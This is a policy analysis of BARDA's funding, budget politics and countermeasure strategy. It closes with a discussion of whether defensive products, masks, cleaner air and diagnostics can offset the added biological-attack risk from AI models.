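Uganda's two recent outbreaks of Sudan virus show how much difference stored doses can make. Uganda declared the first outbreak on September 20, 2022. The first experimental vaccines arrived 79 days later, after the last known patient had recovered, and the planned trial never took place. When Uganda declared another outbreak on January 30, 2025, doses of IAVI's experimental vaccine were already in the country, and researchers had a trial plan ready. They vaccinated the first people four days after the declaration.

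That outbreak ended with 14 cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. But the response was about 75 days faster than in 2022 because doses were already in a freezer and the trial plan was finished. BARDA could prepare for the next Bundibugyo outbreak in the same way, though it would have to keep paying for a vaccine after most people had stopped worrying about the disease. The optional extra doses in BARDA's June request would still be useful if the present outbreak ended before the vaccine was ready.

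## Budgets, canceled projects and political control

President Trump's budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut BARDA's line for advanced research and development from $1.05 billion to $654 million. About $106 million of that drop is staff pay, which ASPR wants to move to a new budget line. With salaries excluded from both years, project funding would fall by $290 million, or 31 percent.

The table combines the 2025 and 2026 figures in ASPR's operating plan with those in its 2027 request.

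| Program | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change from 2026, excluding salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA advanced research and development | $1,015 million | $1,050 million | $654 million | −$290 million |
| Project BioShield | $825 million | $850 million | $725 million | −$125 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $315 million | $308 million | $308 million | None |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $1,000 million | $938 million | None |
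| Industrial-base program | $10 million | $10 million | $327 million | +$325 million |

ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would cut BARDA and BioShield by a combined $415 million and give the program for making common medicines in the United States an increase of more than three-quarters of that amount. It justifies the increase as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers. There is a reasonable case for this, since a shortage of ordinary antibiotics is much more likely in any given year than a smallpox attack. But unlike antibiotics, which hospitals already buy, many of BARDA's products have no large customer except the government.

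ASPR says the smaller BARDA budget would still support work on the most important products for all 17 listed threats. An equal split of $654 million would provide about $38 million per threat and leave nothing for burn injuries or unknown pathogens. In practice, BARDA would have to choose what to fund. For example, ASPR plans to support late-stage trials of one broad-spectrum antibiotic candidate in 2027.

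ASPR has not lowered BARDA's targets for 2027 to match the cut. Approvals come years after the spending, so any damage from the cut would mostly show up in the 2030s.

The request would also end the Hospital Preparedness Program, which gets $240 million a year, and the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers. ASPR wants states and cities to do more of this work themselves. Some may, but a poor state may struggle to replace the money, and local staff are still needed to give people vaccines from federal stockpiles.

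### Congress and the 2027 budget

Congress rejected a larger cut the year before. For 2026, Trump requested $2.83 billion for all of ASPR. The House proposed $3.51 billion and the Senate $3.62 billion, and the final law provided $3.69 billion, more than either. Trump had requested $725 million for BioShield that year too, and Congress provided $850 million.

The House appears to be heading the same way for 2027. Its appropriations committee voted 34 to 28 on June 9 to approve a health spending bill, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would add $105 million for developing and buying countermeasures, though the committee's summary does not divide the increase between BARDA and BioShield. It would also add $65 million for domestic manufacturing, a fifth of the increase the president wants.

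ASPR as a whole would still lose $44 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. The House would therefore have to take more than $200 million from other parts of ASPR to pay for the two increases.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft spending bill for the departments of labor, health and education on November 16. It provides $209.9 billion in base funding, compared with $189.3 billion in the House bill. The higher total gives senators more room to protect health programs but leaves the two chambers about $21 billion apart.

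Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1 without a full-year budget. On September 1 the House passed a stopgap bill that the Senate had already approved (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The bill funds the government at 2026 levels until December 11, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). BARDA was therefore still operating at its 2026 rate in early December, two months into the fiscal year, with no final budget.

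At that rate, the 72-day stopgap gives BARDA's development line about $207 million. That is enough to keep current projects going, but the stopgap makes planning difficult. If BARDA has to decide in November whether to exercise a $90 million option, it won't know whether its budget for the year will be closer to $650 million or $1.1 billion, so the cautious choice is to wait.

The Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), a coalition of drug companies and laboratories, asked Congress for $1.4 billion for BARDA's development work and $1 billion for BioShield, well above 2026 funding levels. Its members would receive some of that money, so the estimate is not neutral. Its request for predictable funding is easier to accept, because a company that knows it will get $50 million a year can plan a trial more cheaply than one that might get $100 million or nothing.

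### The $37 billion estimate

In a plan released in July 2026, PHEMCE, a group of government experts, estimated that BARDA needs $37.1 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, far more than the industry's figure. The estimate covers BioShield and pandemic influenza as well as advanced development.

| Fiscal year | Estimated need | Funding held at the president's 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
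| 2026 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2027 | $13.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2028 | $8.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2029 | $11.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $37.1 billion | $9.3 billion |

PHEMCE estimates a funding gap of $27.9 billion, the difference between the totals. But Congress gave the three programs $2.208 billion in 2026, about $425 million more than the president requested. If it provided the same amount each year from 2027 to 2029, the total would be $6.6 billion against an estimated need of $33.2 billion, leaving a gap of about $26.6 billion.

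The need appears to rise more than sevenfold between 2026 and 2027 because PHEMCE changed how it estimated it. For 2025 it used the money Congress had provided, and for 2026 the president's request. For the remaining three years it used "professional judgement", its term for estimates by each agency's experts of what the work would cost. ASPR says the experts made these estimates without regard to competing priorities, and that the plan does not replace the president's budget.

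PHEMCE estimated the five-year need across all the agencies involved at $66.9 billion. The best-known biological weapon threats (anthrax, botulism, smallpox and the Ebola family of viruses) account for only about $7 billion of that, or a tenth. Emerging diseases and products that work against many threats account for about 65 percent, and pandemic influenza is the largest single threat by cost.

It is much less useful as a guide to what Congress should provide next year. Even the Alliance for Biosecurity, which has a strong incentive to ask for more, requests only $2.8 billion for the same three BARDA programs, about a fifth of PHEMCE's figure for 2027. The president's request, including salaries, is about 13 percent of PHEMCE's figure.

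BARDA would also struggle to spend $13.7 billion well. It had 268 budgeted positions in 2026, or about $8 million in funding per position. If its funding rose to that $13.7 billion, the level PHEMCE estimates for 2027, the same number of positions would mean $51 million each. BARDA could hire more people, but it was already badly short of contracting staff in 2023.

Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations said in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* that the plan is not a coherent program of action, and that the government has trouble setting priorities because responsibility is spread across so many agencies. The $37.1 billion total does not show which work officials should do first if Congress provides a sixth of the money.

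The plan was also late. The law requires a new one every March, but the previous plan came out in March 2024 and this one in July 2026, when the second of its five years was nearly over. Companies could therefore learn little from it about what BARDA might buy in 2026.

### Multiyear contracts and the mRNA cancellations

Developing a vaccine takes longer than a budget year, so Congress lets BARDA promise money it does not yet have. Under the bill published by the House Appropriations Committee (2026), BARDA could sign a contract for up to ten years if it set aside enough money to cover the first year and the cost of ending the contract early. Every such contract must include a clause that ends it if Congress does not fund a later year.

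Funding a ten-year contract one year at a time lets BARDA start more projects than it could if it had to set aside all ten years of funding for each. But such a contract may guarantee the company only one year's money. If the government ends the contract, the company can normally recover the cost of the work it has done and of closing the project, but not the profit it expected to make later. It may also have turned down other work to keep its factory free.

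A project can lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its results. In 2025 the health department canceled an award to Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, then began winding down BARDA's mRNA vaccine work. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways, such as COVID-19 and flu. The department instead funded an older method, in which manufacturers grow a whole virus and inactivate it with a chemical.

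Kennedy had a point about infection, since many vaccinated people still caught COVID-19. Vaccine scientists replied that the vaccines had prevented a great many deaths, and that mRNA was the fastest technology available in 2020. The scientists have the better argument for an emergency stockpile, because a vaccine that keeps people alive in the first months of a pandemic is worth having even if it does not prevent infection.

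The older method has advantages too. Manufacturers have used it for decades, and a whole virus exposes the immune system to many proteins, which may help if one of them mutates. But manufacturers have to grow the virus first, which requires special containment if the pathogen is dangerous, whereas an mRNA manufacturer needs only a genetic sequence. The switch also leaves less for AI to do, because a developer using the virus as it is has no new protein to design.

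ASPR's 2027 budget request still includes vaccines built on technologies that "can rapidly pivot to address any identified threat". A company developing one might reasonably worry about losing support if a later health secretary dislikes the technology.

The risk of cancellation affects whether the company should take BARDA's money at all. Suppose a purchase is due in six years, and there is a 5 percent chance each year (an invented figure) that the government cancels it for political or budget reasons. The chance that it is not canceled in that time is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. At 10 percent a year, it is 53 percent. In the earlier example of a vaccine with 70 percent of its development paid for, the company needed at least a 49 percent chance of the purchase, so it would turn the project down if the cancellation risk were a little over 11 percent a year.

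A company also has a harder time protecting itself against a decision to stop funding a whole technology than against a failed experiment. If it has three BARDA projects, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its funding, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If all three use mRNA and there is a 10 percent chance that officials stop funding mRNA, the chance is at least one in ten. A small firm that has spent years on one technology cannot easily switch to another.

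BARDA needs to be able to stop projects, and its go/no-go milestones already let it drop those that perform badly. Officials might also have good reasons to abandon a technology, such as a safety problem that appeared in several trials. BARDA could reduce the damage by publishing what evidence it would require before abandoning one. It could also offer larger termination payments when it cancels a project that has met all its milestones. Companies would then have less reason to charge more for political risk, though each cancellation would cost the government more.

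### Who controls the money

Congress sets BARDA's budget, but the health department has wide freedom to choose projects within it. Lawmakers can therefore protect the budget and still see it spent on technologies they would not have chosen.

The department has less freedom to move money between programs. The House bill would let it transfer up to 1 percent of its discretionary funds between appropriations, as long as no appropriation grew by more than 3 percent and Congress had 15 days' notice. One percent of BARDA's 2026 development line is $10.5 million. Congress itself canceled or transferred the much larger sums that BioShield lost from its original fund.

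The new budget line for salaries would give ASPR's leaders more control over BARDA. It would combine the pay of 734 employees, including BARDA's 268, and ASPR says its leaders may change how much each office receives. ASPR argues that a central line would improve coordination and oversight. It would also let ASPR respond quickly in a hurricane by moving staff where it needed them. But if ASPR moved BARDA's staff to other work, BARDA's contracts could slow down even though its project budget had not changed.

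ASPR has an interim leader. John Knox, its principal deputy assistant secretary, signed the 2027 budget request as acting head and was still leading the agency when PHEMCE's plan came out in July 2026. The permanent post requires Senate confirmation. Knox signed both an estimate that BARDA needs $13.7 billion in 2027 and a request for about $1.8 billion. The request is smaller because it covers what the president is willing to pay for, not everything experts would like to do. An interim official is in a weak position to argue with the White House about the difference.

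The request would keep ASPR's staff at 950 budgeted positions. That figure does not show how many are filled or how many experienced people have left.

### The agreement between NIH and the War Department

In September 2026 the administration added another way to fund countermeasures when NIH signed an agreement with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department (Edwards, 2026, *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures*).

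NIH will transfer money to a War Department office that handles nuclear, chemical and biological defense. According to the Department of War's *Interagency Agreement*, that office will then award contracts and grants for countermeasures, and NIH will supply scientific data, promising products and expertise. The two agencies rely on the Economy Act, which allows one federal agency to pay another for goods or services.

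The agreement covers "advanced development" of products against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This closely matches BARDA's job. Congress created BARDA to take over promising products from NIH, and the agreement lets NIH send some of them to a military office instead.

The top Democrats on the House and Senate appropriations committees objected that the War Department wanted to "siphon" billions of dollars from NIH for its own budget, according to Law360's *Lawmakers Say DOD To Divert NIH Funds For Defense Budget*. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* likewise describes the agreement as moving money that Congress provided for biomedical research into military biodefense programs.

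The House bill would give NIH's infectious disease institute, which is the NIH party to the agreement, $6.6 billion for 2027. If $2 billion of that went to the War Department, the institute would have less than 70 percent of its budget left for everything else, including HIV research and work on universal flu vaccines.

The administration presents the agreement as a practical division of labor in which NIH provides the scientific expertise and the War Department uses its large contracting operation to turn laboratory results into products. Some recent history supports this view. The health and defense departments ran Operation Warp Speed together, and the Defense Department funded Prenosis's work on sepsis before BARDA did. NIH's usual research grants are also poorly suited to buying manufacturing work from a company.

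Whether the critics are right depends largely on what the War Department buys. An antibody against Marburg virus that civilian hospitals could use would naturally extend NIH's research. Protective equipment designed for soldiers would be much harder to justify as medical research. Congress could check what the money bought if there were a public list of the awards, with the amount NIH paid toward each.

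Even if every award is sensible, the agreement creates a second federal buyer for the same kinds of products. This could help a company that BARDA has turned down, but it could also lead both agencies to fund similar drugs while neither funds a less popular one. Yadav had described this kind of problem two months earlier. To avoid it, BARDA would at least need to know what the War Department was funding before choosing its own projects.

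The agreement lists therapeutics, diagnostics and protective equipment among the products it covers, but not vaccines. It does not clearly exclude them, because one passage introduces the list with "such as", but an mRNA company that lost its BARDA funding could not count on the War Department to replace it.

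## Can funding defense offset AI-enabled biological attack?

The idea of speeding up defensive technology is older than today's AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but people can influence how fast technologies develop and which come first. In biotechnology, he wanted to speed up research on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible. BARDA already funds most of the products on his list.

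Bostrom also wrote that an advance is neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country gains an advantage from it. Such an advance may still help against natural diseases. By this standard, BARDA makes the country safer from attack only if its money helps defenders more than attackers, not merely by speeding up biotechnology.

### The argument for speeding up defense

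In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for governments and other research funders. They modeled it on climate policy, where cleaner energy can limit the damage if it arrives soon enough. They argued that a funder using this approach must be able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and found that both are sometimes possible.

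Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on that paper, describes three kinds of protective technology:

- Defensive technologies reduce harm without changing the dangerous technology, as seat belts do in cars.
- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, like the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less risk. For example, a vaccine for wild animals could use a delivery method that doesn't rely on a spreading virus.

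The vaccines and drugs BARDA funds can reduce the number of people a biological weapon kills, but they do little to stop someone from making one.

Sandberg favors this approach mainly because bans have a mixed record. They have worked best when a technology needed large, visible facilities, few people wanted it, or a single authority could enforce the rules. They have tended to fail when people could develop it cheaply and out of sight. AI models and much of modern biology are closer to the second case. A ban also fails if one developer ignores it, whereas a protective technology can succeed with one willing funder. BARDA was that funder for TPOXX's late development.

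Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar argument in his essay "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). He calls his version "defensive acceleration" and wants protection that does not depend on a central authority. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which people carry pocket devices that detect the virus in the air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions. In this scenario, the outbreak ends within two months, mainly because of filtered air, masks and people staying home.

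The canceled mRNA projects show why central authorities like BARDA worry Buterin. A few officials can end support for a whole technology. But it is hard to see who would pay for a smallpox drug in his decentralized system.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who argued that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years. Society would not have time to build all these defenses, so governments also had to slow down the dangerous technology. In response, Buterin supported legal liability for AI harms and, if that was not enough, being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Two extra years would be far too short for BARDA to develop a new drug from scratch, but it could use them to finish late-stage trials or buy more of the products it already has.

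### What studies of AI assistance have found

AI helps beginners solve biology problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The plausible range was wide, from about 2.6 to 6.9 times, but even the low end is a large effect. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets the experts attempted. The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

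Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work of this kind. Access to AI did not clearly improve their performance. Earlier hands-on studies were brief or had ten or fewer participants.

Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio later read the trial participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026) reported that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models released in 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial, which used models from mid-2025, is therefore weak evidence about the risk today, although a novice using a newer model might still fail in the laboratory.

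Some biologists think people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. The SecureBio group draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so its opinion is worth taking seriously, but it is weaker evidence than a trial with current models would be.

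People with scientific training may be a more immediate concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the AI company Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company described five such cases and that no law required it to act. These cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. They also do not show how common such use is, because Anthropic can see only its own customers and may miss some cases.

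Experts disagree about how well existing safeguards work. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that safeguards are hard to build when nobody knows how some AI systems will behave. But many scientists consider the current measures sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

The difference between advice and laboratory success matters because an attack has to succeed at several stages. Suppose there are four stages and an attacker has a 50 percent chance at each, which gives about a 6 percent chance of completing all four (all these numbers are invented). If AI raises the chance to 70 percent at two of the stages, the overall chance doubles to about 12 percent. If it does so at all four, the overall chance rises to 24 percent, almost four times the original. The studies so far make the first increase easier to believe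 than the second, but the models are improving quickly.

### What BARDA would have to achieve

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that existing countermeasures would prevent 20 percent of the deaths in a serious attack. If AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack, countermeasures would have to prevent 60 percent of the deaths to keep expected deaths the same. If AI quadrupled the chance, they would have to prevent 80 percent. BARDA could not offset that much extra risk with a few good products for familiar threats.

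For BARDA's money to make a large difference, five things have to be true:

- The money changes what companies develop.
- The products help defenders more than attackers.
- They work against agents that nobody foresaw.
- They reach people in time.
- Support lasts until the products are ready, and for as long as the country needs them.

BARDA's funding most clearly changes what companies develop when a product has no commercial market. It makes less difference for sepsis tests, which investors also fund. The canceled mRNA projects and the cuts in the president's 2027 request put lasting support in doubt for almost everything BARDA does.

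Whether a countermeasure favors defenders depends partly on whether it could also help an attacker, and most finished products would help very little. Botulism antitoxin, for example, treats people who have been poisoned but is almost useless as a weapon. Vaccines are a partial exception because a hostile government could vaccinate its own soldiers before an attack. But the target country could use the same vaccine to protect its population, so having it available is still a clear gain for defense.

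A safe product may still fail to stop an attacker who can get around it. Both this risk and the speed of protection vary widely by product type.

| Product | How easily an attacker could design around it | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against one pathogen | Fairly easily, by using a different pathogen | Days to weeks if doses are in stock, months if the vaccine is new |
| Broad-spectrum antiviral | With difficulty inside the virus families it covers, easily outside them | Within days if in stock |
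| Treatment for the injury | With difficulty, if many agents cause the same injury | After people become ill |
| Threat-agnostic diagnostic | With difficulty, because it does not look for one particular agent | From the first patients, but it treats nobody |

### Vaccines, antivirals and tests

A vaccine can give excellent protection against an attack with the pathogen it targets. It also pushes an attacker toward agents that may be harder to make or less deadly, so stockpiling smallpox vaccine is useful even if nobody uses smallpox as a weapon. But a vaccine offers little protection against an unrelated virus.

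Developing a new vaccine after an attack takes time even under favorable conditions. For pandemic influenza, where manufacturers have decades of experience, the government aims to have finished vaccine ready within 12 weeks of declaring a pandemic, according to ASPR's multiyear plan. If 100 people a week were catching a new virus when officials declared the emergency, and the number doubled every week, about 410,000 people a week would be catching it by the end of the twelfth week. Officials would probably slow the spread before then, but the outbreak would still be a disaster by the time a vaccine that met the goal arrived.

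A broad-spectrum antiviral could help much sooner because the government could stockpile it before anyone knew which virus to expect. Most antivirals attack part of the virus, and the virus may become resistant by changing that part. An antiviral could instead target a human protein that several viruses need to copy themselves. A virus cannot change the patient's protein, so it is less likely to become resistant.

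NIH is supporting a drug of this kind, which blocks a human protein that enteroviruses and coronaviruses use. In mice, it worked against several viral infections and protected against sepsis by reducing inflammation. A candidate is now in the studies required before human trials. The body presumably uses the protein too, so blocking it may cause side effects. If these were serious, the drug might still be worth giving to people who were already very ill, but doctors could not give it to a whole city as a precaution.

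Threat-agnostic diagnostics help with the earliest decisions. BARDA has begun a project to develop tests based on metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for a particular pathogen. Software then compares the results with databases of known organisms. Such a test could show that several patients had the same unfamiliar virus and give vaccine developers its genetic sequence. In the example above, discovering the outbreak two weeks earlier would mean starting with 25 new cases a week instead of 100.

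Sequencing can miss a poison such as botulinum toxin, which can make someone ill without leaving a pathogen's genetic material in the blood. A test in a specialist laboratory is also of little use if the first patients go to a clinic that treats them for flu and sends them home. Host-response tests like TriVerity might help doctors decide which patients need sequencing.

### Treating the injury instead of the agent

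BARDA is now extending its approach to radiation and burns to cover bacteria and viruses. A burn, for example, needs much the same care whether it came from a nuclear explosion or a house fire.

In its 2027 budget request, ASPR justifies funding these treatments by saying they could work against many agents, cost less to make and keep available, appeal to commercial buyers, and support manufacturing in the United States. They would also be harder for an attacker to evade, which ASPR does not mention but which may be their greatest advantage against AI-designed weapons. Many viruses can cause the lung failure known as ARDS, so a drug that treated it could help even if doctors had never seen the virus before.

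The weakness of this approach is that people have to become ill first. Suppose a new virus would infect a million people and kill 20,000 of them. A stockpiled drug that prevented a quarter of the deaths would save 5,000 lives, if hospitals had room to treat everyone who needed it. A vaccine that was 80 percent effective could save 16,000 if everyone received it before the outbreak. If the vaccine arrived after 70 percent of the infections had happened, it would save at most 4,800, slightly fewer than the drug would.

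The comparison assumes that the drug works, which is far from certain for drugs that adjust the immune response. A drug that helps one patient by reducing inflammation may harm another who still needs that inflammation to fight the infection. Treating the injury also does not stop an infected person from spreading the virus.

BARDA's shift is still early for biological threats. In July 2026, ASPR described broad-spectrum antivirals and treatments based on a patient's symptoms as "under-represented" among the products in development. For Ebola and related viruses (filoviruses), ASPR's plan mentions only possible evaluation of such treatments, and BARDA excluded them from its request for AI-designed filovirus drugs.

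The commercial appeal of these treatments is also both an advantage and a drawback. A lung drug that hospitals buy every winter is likely to stay in production even if Congress cuts BARDA's budget, but a drug company might have developed it without BARDA.

### One attacker and many possible agents

The most common objection to relying on countermeasures is that an attacker needs only one agent that defenders haven't prepared for. Suppose there are 50 possible agents and the country has good countermeasures against 20. If each agent were equally likely to cause a natural outbreak, the countermeasures would work 40 percent of the time. But an attacker who knew what was in the stockpile could always choose one of the other 30.

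The government publishes much of the information an attacker would need, including its list of threats and many of its purchases. Huie quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt's advice to assume that the enemy is smarter and better resourced, and has had "the opportunity to look at your defences after you construct them." Esvelt therefore prefers physical barriers that keep any pathogen out of people's lungs.

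Broad-spectrum products are one answer to this objection. If five of them covered 45 of the 50 agents, the attacker would have only five left. One of those might be very dangerous, so the country would not be safe, but an attacker forced to use an unfamiliar agent would have more chances to fail. The defender also does not have to prevent every infection, since a treatment that saved even a third of the patients would be worth having.

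Funding defense could also help by deterring attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), by a Harvard group, argues that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving more people abilities that once belonged to government weapons programs. It proposes deterring attacks through resilience, since an enemy has less to gain from attacking a country that can detect an attack, identify the attacker and recover quickly. BARDA's products could contribute by reducing the damage and speeding recovery.

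Funding defense should work better against governments than against individuals. A government considering an attack might decide that it would gain too little to justify the retaliation. Someone who just wants to kill people may be satisfied with a much smaller attack and may not care about getting caught. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that makes a similar distinction. The analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a government program mostly has to be deterred. They propose nine layers of defense because no single measure covers both.

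Deterrence also requires enemies to know about the defenses, which Esvelt's advice would seem to make dangerous. This conflict is smaller for products that work against many diseases. If the government announces that it has plenty of smallpox vaccine, an attacker learns to use something else, but an attacker can do much less with the news of a treatment that works for most severe lung infections.

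### Masks and cleaner air

Protective equipment and clean air can protect people from a pathogen that nobody has identified. A good respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters the air, blocks most airborne particles whatever virus they carry. Filters and ventilation remove these particles from a room. Some supporters favor far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light intended to inactivate airborne microbes while people are in the room. Building owners can install these systems in advance, and the systems work even if nobody notices the outbreak.

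In the earlier example, each infected person gave the virus to two others in a week. If cleaner air and masks prevented 40 percent of those infections, each person would infect an average of 1.2 others. After 12 weeks there would be about 900 new cases a week instead of about 410,000. If they prevented 55 percent, the outbreak would shrink to about 28 new cases a week. Either reduction would give vaccine developers far more time, and a shrinking outbreak might end without a vaccine.

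The cost comparison can also favor equipment. If a new vaccine costs $300 million to develop and has a 30 percent chance of success, as in the earlier example, each successful vaccine costs an average of $1 billion before anyone buys a dose. At a hypothetical $50 each, $1 billion would buy reusable respirators for 20 million health, food and power workers. Against an unknown airborne virus, the respirators look like the better first purchase because they would work on the first day and protect workers the rest of the country depends on.

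Respirators and cleaner air would not replace medicines. Workers would have to wear respirators properly for months, and many would not. Nobody would be wearing one during a secret release of anthrax, so people who had breathed in the spores would need antibiotics. Cleaner air does nothing about contaminated food. People would still need some protection while they wait for a vaccine. People who favor vaccines correctly note that no law of nature prevents developers from making one within days of an attack, but trials and manufacturing still take months.

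BARDA could probably fund a better respirator. In its multiyear plan, ASPR includes protective equipment among the medical devices that FDA specialists review as countermeasures. But it assigns the main respirator work to the CDC, which plans a program to study respirators and check that they meet standards. ASPR does not mention protective equipment in any of the activities it lists for BARDA.

Cleaner air is a worse fit for BARDA because a school's ventilation system is not a medical product, so BARDA would probably need new authority from Congress to pay for one. Improving 500,000 buildings at a hypothetical cost of $20,000 each would also take $10 billion, almost ten times BARDA's development budget for 2026. Schools and employers might pay some of that, because cleaner air should also reduce ordinary winter illness. A program run through building codes, local governments and insurers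 would make more sense than one run by an office that specializes in drug development.

### Tools that also help attackers

A finished vaccine is hard to misuse, but the tools for developing one may be easier to misuse. An AI model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but it could also help someone find them. MIT Technology Review reports that a drug-discovery AI, used this way, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, though a chemist would still have had to make and test any of them.

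By Bostrom's standard, a tool that helps both sides equally is neutral for security. In practice, the two sides may not be able to use it equally well. A drug company that gets a good design from an AI model still needs a factory and years of trials to win FDA approval, while an attacker faces no such regulatory delay. But companies and governments have far more scientists, laboratories and money. Funding from a health agency is therefore not enough to show that a tool favors defense.

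Datasets raise the same problem. Sequencing tests need large, carefully checked databases to identify pathogens and predict which drugs will work against them, and NIH already supports such databases. Doctors need this information to treat resistant infections, but some of the more detailed data might also interest an attacker. The records most useful for diagnosis are often different from those most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous, so a funder could share the diagnostic records widely and restrict access to the more dangerous ones.

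A university could limit misuse of a sensitive model or dataset by keeping it on a secure computer and letting approved researchers use it without downloading it. This slows research and may exclude good scientists in poorer countries, so it makes sense only for the riskiest material. A funder could also use its contracts to require developers to assess a tool's potential for misuse before releasing it, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

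BARDA's published terms offer some protection. They ban gain-of-function research, provide for checks on strains and give BARDA an early look at manuscripts. But these rules mainly concern laboratory work, and they do not appear to require a misuse assessment for an AI model or to limit who can use one. BARDA also requires published datasets to be open to the public, which could work against controlled access if the rule were applied without exceptions.

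A better rule would keep most data open and let BARDA's reviewers restrict a dataset or model when they could explain what harm it might enable. They should decide this before the work begins. Sandberg notes that the US military resented the electronic locks it had to add to nuclear weapons, and may have deliberately set their codes to all zeros. A university that expected to publish its model would have similar reasons to resist a late restriction, and copies might already be circulating by then.

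### Proposals for a larger role

In the multiyear plan, government experts estimate that the health agencies need $22.46 billion over five years for products and tools that work against many threats. This is a third of the plan's total and the largest concrete proposal for this kind of work. BARDA's part would include sequencing tests, wearable sensors, broad-spectrum antivirals, treatments for symptoms, and AI that speeds up development. These are the right things to fund against an unfamiliar weapon, but the amount is unrealistic given how little Congress has provided for Disease X, BARDA's program for unknown diseases.

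Congress could start on a much smaller scale by reserving 15 percent of BARDA's development budget for products that do not depend on knowing the agent. In 2026, that share would have been about $158 million. BARDA already spends some money on such products, so the rule would matter most when budgets fell and officials were tempted to protect only products with an established purchase requirement. The rule would leave less money for the listed threats, some of which still have no approved treatment.

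Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center set out a wider framework that covers prevention, detection, attribution (identifying the attacker), readiness and response, and resilience. BARDA clearly has a role in developing tests and medicines, but others are responsible for much of the rest. The section on prevention, for example, covers general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialized AI tools and DNA screening. Measures in each of these areas could reduce the number of attacks that BARDA's products have to deal with. In the invented example where AI quadrupled the risk, if safeguards limited the increase to a doubling, countermeasures would have to prevent 60 percent of deaths instead of 80 percent.

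The Belfer report also includes work by Shankar Sundaram on a national "data foundry", an organized effort to produce biological data, in a framework that makes AI central to resilience. BARDA would be a useful partner because it funds animal studies, manufacturing work and clinical trials, and can inspect results from products that fail. An AI model meant to predict which vaccines will spoil in storage needs examples of vaccines that did, but companies seldom have much reason to publish failures. BARDA could ask for these results in a common format in new contracts, pay companies for the extra work, and control access to trade secrets and the riskiest biological data.

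A cheaper reform would be to change how BARDA chooses products. Its reviewers judge a proposal's relevance on eight points, and they could add a ninth for how easily an attacker could get around the product and how much protection would remain if one tried to do so. A vaccine for a single pathogen could still win funding if that pathogen was dangerous enough. But a drug that worked against three virus families would get credit for its breadth, even if the government had a purchase requirement for only one of them. BARDA would have to keep the detailed assessments secret, because a published list of every product's weaknesses would help attackers most.
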